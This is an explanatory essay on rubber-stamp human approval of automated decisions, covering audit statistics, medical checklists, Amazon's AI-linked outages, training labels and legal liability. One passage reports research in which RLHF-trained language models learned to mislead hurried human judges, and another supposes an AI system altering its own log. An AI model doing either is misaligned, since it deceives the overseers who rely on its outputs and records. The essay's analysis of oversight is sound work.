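Ghanem goes further and suggests replacing case-by-case approval with audits of a sample when there are too many cases to review properly. The machine would act within limits a named person had set in advance, and only where its actions were easy to reverse or verify. He predicts that sampled audits would catch more errors than approvals at high volume, but nobody has tested this directly. For payments, the approach would also depend on whether the company could get its money back after an audit found a mistake.

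### What an approval is worth as evidence

An auditor who looks at a single payment has a slightly different question from the managers: how much more likely is this payment to be correct, given that the clerk approved it? The answer depends on how often the clerk approves correct payments compared with wrong ones. Statisticians call this comparison a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of approval if the payment is correct ÷ chance of approval if it is wrong

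Suppose the clerk approves every correct payment. If the clerk catches 90% of the wrong ones, and so approves 10% of them, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. If the clerk catches only 13.6%, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.16. If the clerk approves everything, the ratio is 1, and an approval is no evidence that the payment is correct.

The auditor multiplies the ratio by the odds, before the approval, that a payment is correct. If 1% of payments are wrong, those odds are 99 to 1. An approval with a ratio of 10 raises them to 990 to 1, so about one approved payment in 1,000 is wrong. A ratio of 1.16 raises them only to about 115 to 1, so about one in 116 is wrong.

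The ratio also accounts for wrongly rejected payments. A clerk who rejected 90% of all payments at random would catch 90% of the wrong ones, but the ratio would be 1.

The calculation also shows what happens when a log mixes real and nominal approvals. Suppose some of the company's clerks review carefully, catching 90% of errors and never rejecting a correct payment, while others approve everything unread. Every log entry is marked "approved", with no record of which kind of clerk handled the payment.

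| Share of payments that clerks approve unread | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Remaining loss per payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | €10 |
| 10% | 5.3 | €19 |
| 50% | 1.8 | €55 |
| 100% | 1 | €100 |

If clerks approve one payment in ten without reading it, the ratio falls by almost half for every approval in the log. A reader who can't tell the approvals apart has to give a careful one the same low weight as an unread one.

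Something similar happened at a children's hospital that required two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses that needed a double-check. For 92.5% of these doses, the nurses did a "primed" check, in which one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the expected dose. They checked independently for only 36 doses (1%) and did not complete a double-check for the rest.

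Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between mandatory double-checks and fewer errors. They did find fewer errors when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, perhaps because the nurses had a reason to look. If the hospital's charts recorded only that two nurses had checked a dose, nobody could have identified the 36 independent checks afterwards.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, warn that studies often count a double-check as done if someone documented it, whether or not the second nurse checked independently.

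The invoice company would lose money by recording nominal and real approvals alike, even if its managers knew exactly how many were nominal. Suppose clerks approve half the payments unread, and the automated check still costs €20. The managers know that the average remaining loss is €55, so they buy the check for every payment, which brings the average cost of checks and remaining losses to €26.05 per payment. If the log marked the unread approvals, the managers would buy the check only for those, since it would save only €8.90 on each carefully reviewed payment. The average cost would fall to €20.50.

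## What does an organisation fail to learn from nominal approvals?

Managers who never audit their approvals can still learn from failures, such as when a patient wins an appeal or a website goes down. Someone looks up what happened, writes down a cause and decides what to change, and the approval log affects each of these steps.

### From a wrong refusal to a remedy

Suppose a patient appeals one of Smith's refusals and wins, because the medical file contained a good reason for the test. The insurer's quality team finds the entry "approved by J. Smith" and assumes a doctor read the file and misjudged it. The team records the cause as "reviewer error" and sends Smith on a refresher course about vitamin D tests. The course makes no difference, because she returns to the same queue, where she still spends two seconds on each case and doesn't open the files.

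If the entry had read "decided automatically, not reviewed", the team would have had no reviewer to retrain. It would have had to ask why the software refused the claim, and perhaps who chose to run it without a reviewer.

A good investigator would find this out anyway by asking Smith how long she spent on the case. After the San Francisco overdose, for example, the hospital looked past the individual mistakes to a busy pharmacy and a confusing ordering program. The damage is harder to undo when a team adds up many cases. Suppose patients win 60 appeals in a year, and twelve doctors each signed five of the overturned refusals. Sorting the cases by doctor would show twelve unremarkable records, while sorting them by software rule might show that 45 of the 60 came from one rule about vitamin D. The team could use the log to sort either way, but after writing "reviewer error" 60 times, it will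 probably sort by reviewer.

ESReDA (2015), a European association of safety and reliability specialists, lists analyses that stop at direct causes among the symptoms of a failure to learn. "Reviewer error" is a direct cause. It is accurate, since Smith did approve the refusal, but incomplete. ESReDA also lists a dilemma between learning and fear of liability, and an insurer may well prefer a finding about one doctor to one about software that has refused thousands of claims.

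Nominal approvals also produce no near misses. When a reviewer stops a wrong refusal, there is evidence of an error that hurt nobody, and Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations that use AI to learn from such cases. Smith stops almost nothing, so her employer learns about errors only from affected patients. Her managers may take the lack of rejections as a sign that the software works. If nobody reviewed the cases, there would be no rejections either, but everyone would know that the lack of review was the reason.

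### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

Journalists linked several Amazon outages in late 2025 and early 2026 to the company's AI coding tools. A December outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which draws on a Financial Times report. According to Fortune's (2026) account of the same report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Employees told the Financial Times that the outage was at least the second such disruption in recent months, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

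Amazon replied in February that the cause was "user error", namely misconfigured access controls, and that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. According to Engadget, the company also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the employee had broader permissions than expected. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live production systems.

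*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in one week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and locked shoppers out of the checkout. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the failures listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. The newspaper, which saw both versions of the document, reported that someone deleted that line before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

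Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, describes the reported remedy, which would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

Amazon disputed this too, saying that only one of the March incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had allowed "an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". It also denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

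Yet NDTV, citing internal documents that Business Insider obtained, reports that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document each change in an approval tool and get two people to review it. This may be compatible with Amazon's denial, because the reported rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI.

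Amazon's "user error" is a better finding than the insurer's "reviewer error" because both of Amazon's statements also name a fault in the system, either overly broad permissions or controls that let a mistake spread, and the company says it fixed these. "Unrelated to AI" is harder to accept for an incident in which an AI tool gave the bad advice. Amazon presumably means that an engineer reading the old wiki directly could have made the same mistake, which may be true. But an organisation that records such cases as "user error" without mentioning AI can't later count how often AI advice misleads its engineers, and it would need that count to decide how closely to review AI-assisted work.

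None of these reports describes a reviewer who approved a harmful change without reading it, so the case is an imperfect test of nominal approval. The largest reported loss came from an outage on 5 March, when, according to NDTV, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an outage three days earlier, to which its AI assistant Q had contributed.

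Investigators who find that nobody reviewed a change may decide that the missing review was the cause and add a reviewer, without examining the system or asking whether a reviewer would have noticed the fault. Amazon reportedly responded by requiring two reviewers. If those reviewers start approving changes without reading them, the next investigation will begin with the people who approved the change.

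The Next Web quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice president in Amazon's security division, as saying that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". In October, Terkowitz (2026) told Amazon engineers in the memo *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that counts of code changes and reviews are "deeply flawed" measures of work because they are disconnected from what matters. Terkowitz added that these measures still correlate well with results, so Amazon has not given up on them.

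### Safety work that cannot find a problem

In 2014 the safety researcher Andrew Rae and colleagues gave the name "probative blindness" to safety activity that raises people's confidence but cannot reveal a problem. A simple test is whether the activity would have turned out differently if the system had been unsafe. Smith's approvals fail this test because she would have clicked either way. Having 300,000 such approvals proves no more than having 300, but it probably reassures a manager more.

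Bishop (2014) summarises the idea as people "ignoring or not seeking contrary evidence" in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Ignoring evidence and not seeking it need different remedies. A manager who ignores a reviewer's warnings should start listening to them, but Smith's manager receives no warnings and could get some only by changing what she does.

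One example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had produced a safety case for the aircraft (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe to fly). *Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, which found that producing the safety case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". Haddon-Cave also found that people had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported BAE's work without reading its reports.

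QinetiQ's support was a nominal approval. With a finished safety case and an independent adviser supporting it, the Ministry of Defence probably had less reason to examine the aircraft than it would have had without them. That doesn't make safety cases useless in general. *Ethical Assurance* reports that there is no conclusive evidence of how well they work, partly because industries prepare them so differently.

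An organisation may keep a nominal approval step because it satisfies a regulator or reassures a customer, even if it never stops an error. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, similarly argue that safety work is primarily a performance, which may help to prevent injuries but also serves other purposes.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a general explanation in 1977. Organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and an organisation without them would look negligent or irrational. When such a structure gets in the way of the work, the organisation keeps it on paper and lets staff do the job as they need to, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Close inspection would end this arrangement, so decoupled organisations tend to avoid inspection and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

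This would explain why an insurer might never plant errors in Smith's queue, although the test is inexpensive. After a bad result, the insurer would lose the legitimacy it keeps the approval step for. Its managers need not be cynical, since they may sincerely trust their doctors and see no reason to test them. Researchers don't seem to test human oversight much either. *LAAF* reviewed 122 studies of accountability in language model applications and found that the governance literature measures neither human oversight nor redress, though that could also be because the field is young.

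### Four checks out of thirteen

Surgical checklists show how much a record can differ from the work done. Before the first incision, the team is supposed to stop and confirm details aloud, such as the patient's name, the procedure and any antibiotics. Someone then records that the team completed the checklist.

In *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, Levy and colleagues (2012) sent observers to watch 142 operations at a children's hospital. The hospital's own data showed 100% compliance with the pre-incision part of the checklist, but the observers saw no operation in which the team completed every item. On average, teams completed 4 of the 13.

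These teams did about a third of the checklist, though this was one hospital and a team could have checked something silently. The record had no way to show partial completion, so each operation counted as complete.

In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, Haynes and colleagues found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once the hospitals introduced a checklist. Urbach and colleagues then studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had asked hospitals to report their use of checklists publicly. In their 2014 paper, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, although the hospitals had reported very high compliance. A hospital with data like these can't find out whether its checklist works.

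Lucian Leape, a physician known for his work on patient safety, argued in an accompanying editorial that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because teams were not really using it. Other explanations are possible. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, and the 2009 study had no control group, so something else may have caused part of the drop it reported. The compliance figures should have helped decide between these explanations, but after Levy's findings nobody could assume they were accurate. If the hospitals had recorded how many items each team completed, Urbach could have compared thorough teams with careless ones.

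The children's hospital improved once it knew the real figure. Its researchers reported in 2014 that observers saw teams complete far more of the checklist after the hospital had changed it and trained staff over several rounds. A hospital that believed its compliance was already 100% would have had no reason to start that work.

### How false reports became routine in the US Army

Smith's click takes two seconds, and she may hardly think of it as a statement. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College studied people who knew they were signing something untrue. For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), they talked with groups of officers, from captains to colonels, and with Pentagon staff. They concluded that officers routinely said they had met requirements when they had not, and that many no longer thought of this as lying.

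Wong found in 2002 that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into the 256 days available each year. They could not do it all, but they still had to report on each item. In one unit that Wong and Gerras describe, the most capable soldier in a squad took an online course nine times so that everyone in the squad had a certificate.

The habit spread partly because an officer who reported the truth would look worse than the others, who reported 100%. Superiors seldom questioned the figures, because they had to send equally good figures to their own superiors. Officers also used milder words for what they did, such as "checking the box", and could tell themselves that the requirement was pointless.

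The false reporting was not limited to pointless requirements. One officer admitted that, in a report on a colleague's possible brain injury, he had changed the colleague's distance from a bomb blast so that the colleague would not be evacuated. Perhaps the strongest reason to worry about approvals that seem too trivial to matter is that people who get used to signing for reviews they didn't do may carry the habit over to cases in which someone depends on the signature.

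Wong and Gerras's account shows what the Army's leaders failed to learn from false reports, though it can't show how common such reports are because the sample wasn't random. From honest reports, the leaders would have learned every year that they were demanding 41 days more training than commanders had time for. Because the reports showed full compliance, they had no reason to cut requirements and could keep adding them. Wong and Gerras recommended that the Army impose fewer requirements and accept reports of less than 100% compliance.

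If an insurer's doctors recorded that they had no time to read 95% of their files, managers would know that they had to either hire more doctors or stop claiming that doctors review refusals.

### When approvals become training data

Managers and investigators who read the approvals can at least become suspicious. Organisations also use approvals as proof that the software is accurate, or as labels, which are the answers a new version learns to treat as correct.

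Suppose the insurer's software refuses 10,000 claims and 1,000 of those refusals are wrong. Smith and her colleagues catch 50 of the wrong ones and approve the other 9,950 refusals, so the log contains 950 approvals of wrong refusals. If the insurer counts each approval as a correct decision, it will report that its software is 99.5% accurate, when the true figure is 90%.

Now suppose the insurer's engineers build a new version that handles all 10,000 claims correctly. They test both versions against the doctors' recorded decisions.

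| | Agreement with the approval log | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, which refuses all 10,000 claims | 99.5% | 90% |
| New version, which makes no errors | 90.5% | 100% |

The new version pays the 950 claims that the doctors wrongly let the software refuse, and the test counts each payment as a mistake. So the engineers would discard the new version, though it is perfect, and keep the old one. If they trained a version on these labels instead, it would learn to repeat 95% of the old errors.

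More data would not help. A model trained on enough examples can often average out people's random labelling mistakes, but unread approvals copy the software's own answers, so they repeat its errors in the same kinds of case. A new version trained on them learns those errors as if they were rules.

If the log marked these refusals "not reviewed", the engineers would know they had no labels. They could pay doctors to read a random 500 of the files in full, which would take about 42 hours at five minutes each. The doctors would find around 50 wrong refusals, and the new version would come out well ahead in a test on those 500 files. Successful appeals would also make fairly reliable labels, but few patients appeal.

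Kasneci and Kasneci cite research on a related problem called model collapse. Models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output, without enough fresh data, can lose the rare cases. Many data teams therefore try to keep machine-generated material out of their training sets. A refusal marked "approved by J. Smith" could pass such a filter as a human judgement, even though a machine produced all of it. Their paper is a perspective and does not measure how often this happens.

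The closest direct evidence is about hurried review and comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025). Wen and colleagues trained language models to win human approval, then had people judge the answers within a few minutes. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and about 18 for programming problems.

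Those judges did examine the answers, so their approvals were not nominal. Hurried approval seems to reward answers that look right. Unread approval rewards good and bad answers alike, so a model trained on it would mostly reproduce its predecessor. An organisation with both kinds of reviewer could get both effects, and its approval rate would still be high.

### Names and times

A nominal approval can still help an investigator because it records a name and a time. After an outage, engineers need to know which change went live just before it and whom to call. Approval records can also show that the approvals were nominal. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum could calculate that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim because Cigna counted the refusals its doctors signed. If an insurer replaced its doctors' approvals with "not reviewed" and kept nothing else, an investigator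 would have less evidence.

However, a plain system log can hold the same details, including the time, the software version, the data the software used, the rule it applied and the person who put it into service. The name of the rule would be far more useful for understanding the insurer's 60 successful appeals than the names of twelve doctors.

Amazon appears to do something like this with its AI agents. According to The Next Web, each agent has its own identity, and a log entry reads "this agent did this on behalf of Eric" instead of "Eric did this". An investigator still gets a name, but doesn't waste time asking Eric what he saw when he approved the action. Brandwine says the person who deployed an agent remains responsible if its script causes an outage. An investigator could stop at Eric as easily as at Smith, so it would help if the log also named whoever set the agent's permissions.

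An approver may also remember things that no log contains, such as a manager's instruction to hurry, but they can be a witness without being recorded as having approved anything. If investigators suspect that the AI system altered its own log, a separate approval record gives them a timestamp that the system did not write. A logging service that the system cannot edit would provide this just as well, without anyone having to click an approval button.

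## Who is liable when the record says a person approved?

Approval logs also serve as evidence in lawsuits, where they can affect who pays for a mistake. Suppose a hospital's software marks a brain scan as normal. Dr Lee, a staff radiologist, approves the result after three seconds without opening the images. The patient, who has a brain bleed, goes home untreated and suffers permanent damage.

The patient could sue Lee, the hospital or the company that made the software. Lee is liable for negligence if a reasonably careful radiologist would have looked at the images. The hospital may be liable for its own decisions, such as how many scans it gave Lee, and most legal systems also hold employers liable for their employees' negligence at work. The software company may be liable for a defective product or careless design. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the field,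 notes that traditional doctrine puts liability on clinicians and argues that the law will have to spread it more widely as software does more of the work.

Lee's approval probably helps the software company most, because the company can argue that a doctor examined the scan and made the final decision. The hospital gains less, since it usually has to pay for Lee's negligence anyway. Although the hospital can pay the damages, Lee alone would bear the loss of her medical licence or a criminal sentence.

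### The safety driver in Tempe

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares someone in Lee's position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the person nearest to it.

One of her cases is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. A preliminary federal report found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software drove. With that braking on, the car would probably have stopped in time. Yet the local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was likely not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

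Elish published her paper before the criminal case ended. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators concluded that the probable cause of the accident was her looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Uber settled with the victim's family, but only Vasquez faced criminal punishment.

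Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer instead of the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. If early publicity helps create a moral crumple zone, approval logs could make the problem worse, because they identify the approver on the first day. This is an inference from her cases, as Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not approval records or legal liability.

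### Quasi-automation

Like Green, Wagner worries that a company may be able to avoid the rules on fully automated decisions, such as those in EU data protection law, by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Wagner calls this quasi-automation.

Wagner's example is border police who search airline passengers after software flags them. The officers are formally free to ignore flags, but Wagner thinks they follow nearly all of them, partly because each search also tests whether the software works. The officers are personally liable for mistakes, while he found no framework for holding the software's developers liable.

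Wagner suggests seven signs of quasi-automation. The first four are that the person has little time, few qualifications, little support and incomplete information. Another is that they have to adapt to the system, and a sixth is that they lack the authority to change its decisions or hardly ever use it. The last is liability, because the more of it an operator carries, the more likely it is that the organisation put them there for that purpose.

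Smith, the insurer's doctor, has the qualifications and authority but lacks time and information, and she almost never disagrees with the software. Wagner does not say how many signs are enough, so a court that adopted his test would have to weigh them.

He would extend the rules for full automation to cases like hers, and he wants the law to stop assuming that either the person or the machine must be at fault. His model is aviation, where an EU regulation on incident reporting calls for a culture that doesn't punish front-line staff for decisions in line with their training and experience, unless they were grossly negligent or broke the rules on purpose.

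Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, also want the law to distinguish between kinds of human involvement. They use the term "trivial monitoring" for arrangements where a person can only let the machine proceed or stop it, and they expect tiredness, automation bias and lack of courage to be particular problems there. They also argue that when a person and a machine pass a task back and forth, the result is easier to explain, but it is harder to say who is responsible. A single yes-or-no approval would then make responsibility look simple while revealing very little about how the decision was made.

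These are proposals for what the law should do. Under ordinary negligence law, an insurer or hospital can't escape liability just by showing that its own employee approved the output.

### What mock jurors think of disagreement

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI might affect that judgement in a randomised experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave 1,334 American adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by the radiology software company AZmed, describes five versions of the case. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI and, if so, whether the AI had also missed the problem.

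When the AI had found the brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI and 50.0% when the AI had also missed the bleed. The gap between the last two figures could easily be chance, so the radiologist's legal position got worse when the AI disagreed but did not clearly improve when it agreed. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something an AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

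In some versions, participants also learned how often the AI was wrong, which made them less likely to penalise the radiologist, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. It seems reasonable to forgive a doctor for overruling an AI that often raises false alarms.

A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, asked 282 participants about a missed brain bleed and varied whether the radiologist had reviewed the scan once or twice. Of those told it was reviewed once, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those told it was reviewed twice, although the wrong conclusion and the harm to the patient were the same. With about 140 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points. Penn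 State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Bernstein as saying that people's perceptions of AI, and their effect on liability, are changing quickly.

A hospital could respond by having its radiologists look twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* quotes Brian Sheppard, a law professor and one of the researchers, as saying that such results can help hospitals decide which workflow to require. But a hospital could also add a box marked "second review completed", which a hurried radiologist would tick without looking again. If jurors believed the box, they would be more lenient towards a radiologist who had not done the second review.

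Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested treatment decisions instead of missed diagnoses. They repeated an experiment that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had run with 2,000 Americans, and added participants from Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. Everyone read about a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor gave her either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

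| Participants | Dose the doctor gave | Rating if the AI had recommended it | Rating if the AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Among the Americans, the AI's agreement made a difference of about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave. It had a clear effect among the German physicians only for the nonstandard dose, and among the other Germans only for the standard one. The effects were modest, and the study excluded nearly half of its American recruits because they failed attention checks or did not finish.

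Together, the experiments suggest that a doctor who worries about lawsuits has a reason to go along with the machine. If the doctor overrules it and is wrong, the log will show that the doctor ignored a warning. If both are wrong, the doctor seems no worse off than without the machine.

None of the experiments tested a nominal approval. The doctors in them made real decisions, some of them bad, whereas Lee never opened the images. A juror who saw only her log entry might treat her like the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. A juror who learned about the three seconds might be much harsher, as the follow-up study hints, but nobody has tested this. Participants could blame only the doctor, not the hospital or the software company, so the results can't show whether an approval shifts blame among the three. They also answered without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors.

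### Ten thousand documents a month

In the juror experiments, the patient sued over a medical error. A false signature can also be a legal wrong even when the decision it approves is correct, as American mortgage companies learned after the housing crash.

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. To win without a trial, it usually files an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who knows what the loan records show. As defaults rose, lenders gave this job to people who signed far more affidavits than they could check, a practice known as robo-signing.

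Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute if he did nothing else at work. He lacked personal knowledge of the facts he swore to, and he did not sign in front of a notary, though the documents stated that he had.

GMAC filed one of Stephan's affidavits in a case against Nicolle Bradbury, a Maine homeowner who had fallen behind on her payments. Her lawyer questioned Stephan under oath in June 2010. The judge then cancelled the ruling against her, found that GMAC had filed the affidavit in bad faith, and ordered it to pay her related legal costs. The bad faith finding did not depend on whether she owed the money. On appeal in 2011, Maine's highest court called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice" but upheld the judge's decision not to hold GMAC in contempt.

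In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the money went to relief for borrowers, such as smaller loan balances, and about $1.5 billion went to people who had lost their homes. The settlement covered other abuses besides the false signatures, such as mishandled requests for easier loan terms. Because the companies settled, no court ruled on the states' accusations. The settlement's new rules required anyone who signed an affidavit to have reviewed the records personally.

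Much of the blame here moved up to the companies and, in one case, to an executive. Lorraine Brown ran DocX, a firm whose staff signed other people's names on more than a million mortgage documents. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud and received a five-year prison sentence in 2013. Her case involved forgery, which is worse than signing your own name without reading.

Smith's click is also less serious than Stephan's signature in one respect, because he was swearing to a court and she is making an entry in a company's log. But if her employer relies on that entry to tell a patient that a doctor made the decision, the employer may be deceiving the patient or breaking a promise.

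### Cigna's doctors in court

The California lawsuit over PxDx is about such a promise. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a former company doctor says, "We literally click and submit." The plaintiffs, who rely on the disputed figure of 1.2 seconds per refusal, named two Cigna companies as defendants and none of the doctors. So the doctors who signed have not become a moral crumple zone in this case so far.

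The judge rejected Cigna's "pushes the button" reading of the plans, even though he assumed that he owed Cigna the deference courts often give a benefit plan's administrator on what the plan means. He let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms, and another under California law, which lets only a licensed clinician refuse care as medically unnecessary.

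The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the plaintiffs' claim against Cigna for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. A nominal approval may therefore show that an insurer used an improper process, but not that it owes anyone the price of a test. The judge held that a court could instead order Cigna to change how it handles claims.

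In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, Cigna also says its letters gave patients the specific reason for each refusal and explained how to appeal. It says its doctors would reverse a refusal if they received evidence that the test was necessary, and that many patients who used in-network doctors should never have had to pay the bill.

Only two of the six original plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, remain in the case after Abdulhussein Abbas left on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). They want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna refused in this way. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*, from later that month, proposed that they file their arguments for doing so by 29 October and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The existing schedule put the trial at the end of November 2027. A similar case is under way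 in Connecticut. No court has yet found that Cigna's doctors failed to review claims.

Debby Day, a doctor who worked at Cigna for almost 15 years, said she often found errors in the files nurses had prepared, such as the wrong patient or the wrong body part (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). In one file, which Day corrected, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day said her managers cared more about speed and warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. If a court believed similar evidence about a doctor who approved claims unread, it would have good reason to put most of the blame on the employer.

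### The software maker's liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue the makers of software, including AI systems, which it expressly treats as products. Member states have to write the directive into their own laws, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

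A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, the maker's instructions, how people will foreseeably use the product, and whether it can keep learning after release. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses, so a patient like Van Terheyden could not use it to recover a $350 bill.

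The rules on evidence may help Lee's patient most. A claimant who shows that their claim is plausible can get a court order requiring the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

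However, the disclosure duty falls on the defendant, and in this example the hospital holds the approval log. If the patient sues only the software company, national rules will determine whether the hospital has to reveal that Lee took three seconds.

The directive also limits how far the maker can use Lee's approval as a defence. If a defect and someone else's act or omission both contributed to the damage, the maker's liability to the injured person stays the same. Suppose the patient's losses are €300,000 and a court thinks Lee's carelessness contributed twice as much as the defect. The patient can still collect the full €300,000 from the maker. The maker may then be able to recover some of it from the hospital, depending on national law. Only fault on the side of the injured person can reduce what the maker owes.

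A radiologist's approval should not help the software's maker much once the patient has proved a defect. It might help earlier, when the court is deciding whether the software was defective. The maker could point to instructions telling radiologists to read every scan, and argue that the software was safe when hospitals followed them. The patient could reply that the maker should have foreseen three-second approvals, especially if the maker designed a screen that shows hundreds of results an hour with a button to accept them all.

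The maker could rely on the same instructions if the log said "not reviewed". Its position might even be stronger, because the hospital would have admitted ignoring them. No court has yet applied the new rules to an AI system with a human approver, so any claim about which argument will win is a prediction.

### Is it safer to admit that nobody looked?

Where the law does not require a review, it makes sense for a hospital or insurer that did not do one to record "not reviewed" and avoid being accused of deceit over a false record. The patient could still argue that a careful hospital would have had someone look.

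Where the law requires a review, as California's rule about licensed clinicians does, admitting that no one reviewed a decision proves that the organisation broke the law. The judge in the Cigna case reasoned that Californians can no longer choose an insurance plan that lets software decide medical necessity in return for a lower premium. If an insurer there wrote "decided automatically, not reviewed" on a refusal based on medical necessity, it would give the patient's lawyer the main fact to prove. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case are still looking for that evidence, and Cigna has given them nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

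A false record of approval hides the breach but adds a second possible wrong, as it did for GMAC. How much it adds to liability in a case like Cigna's is unclear, because the judge did not have to decide whether Cigna's letters deceived anyone. The plaintiffs had alleged a breach of the rule about clinicians, which was enough for him to let the California claim proceed.

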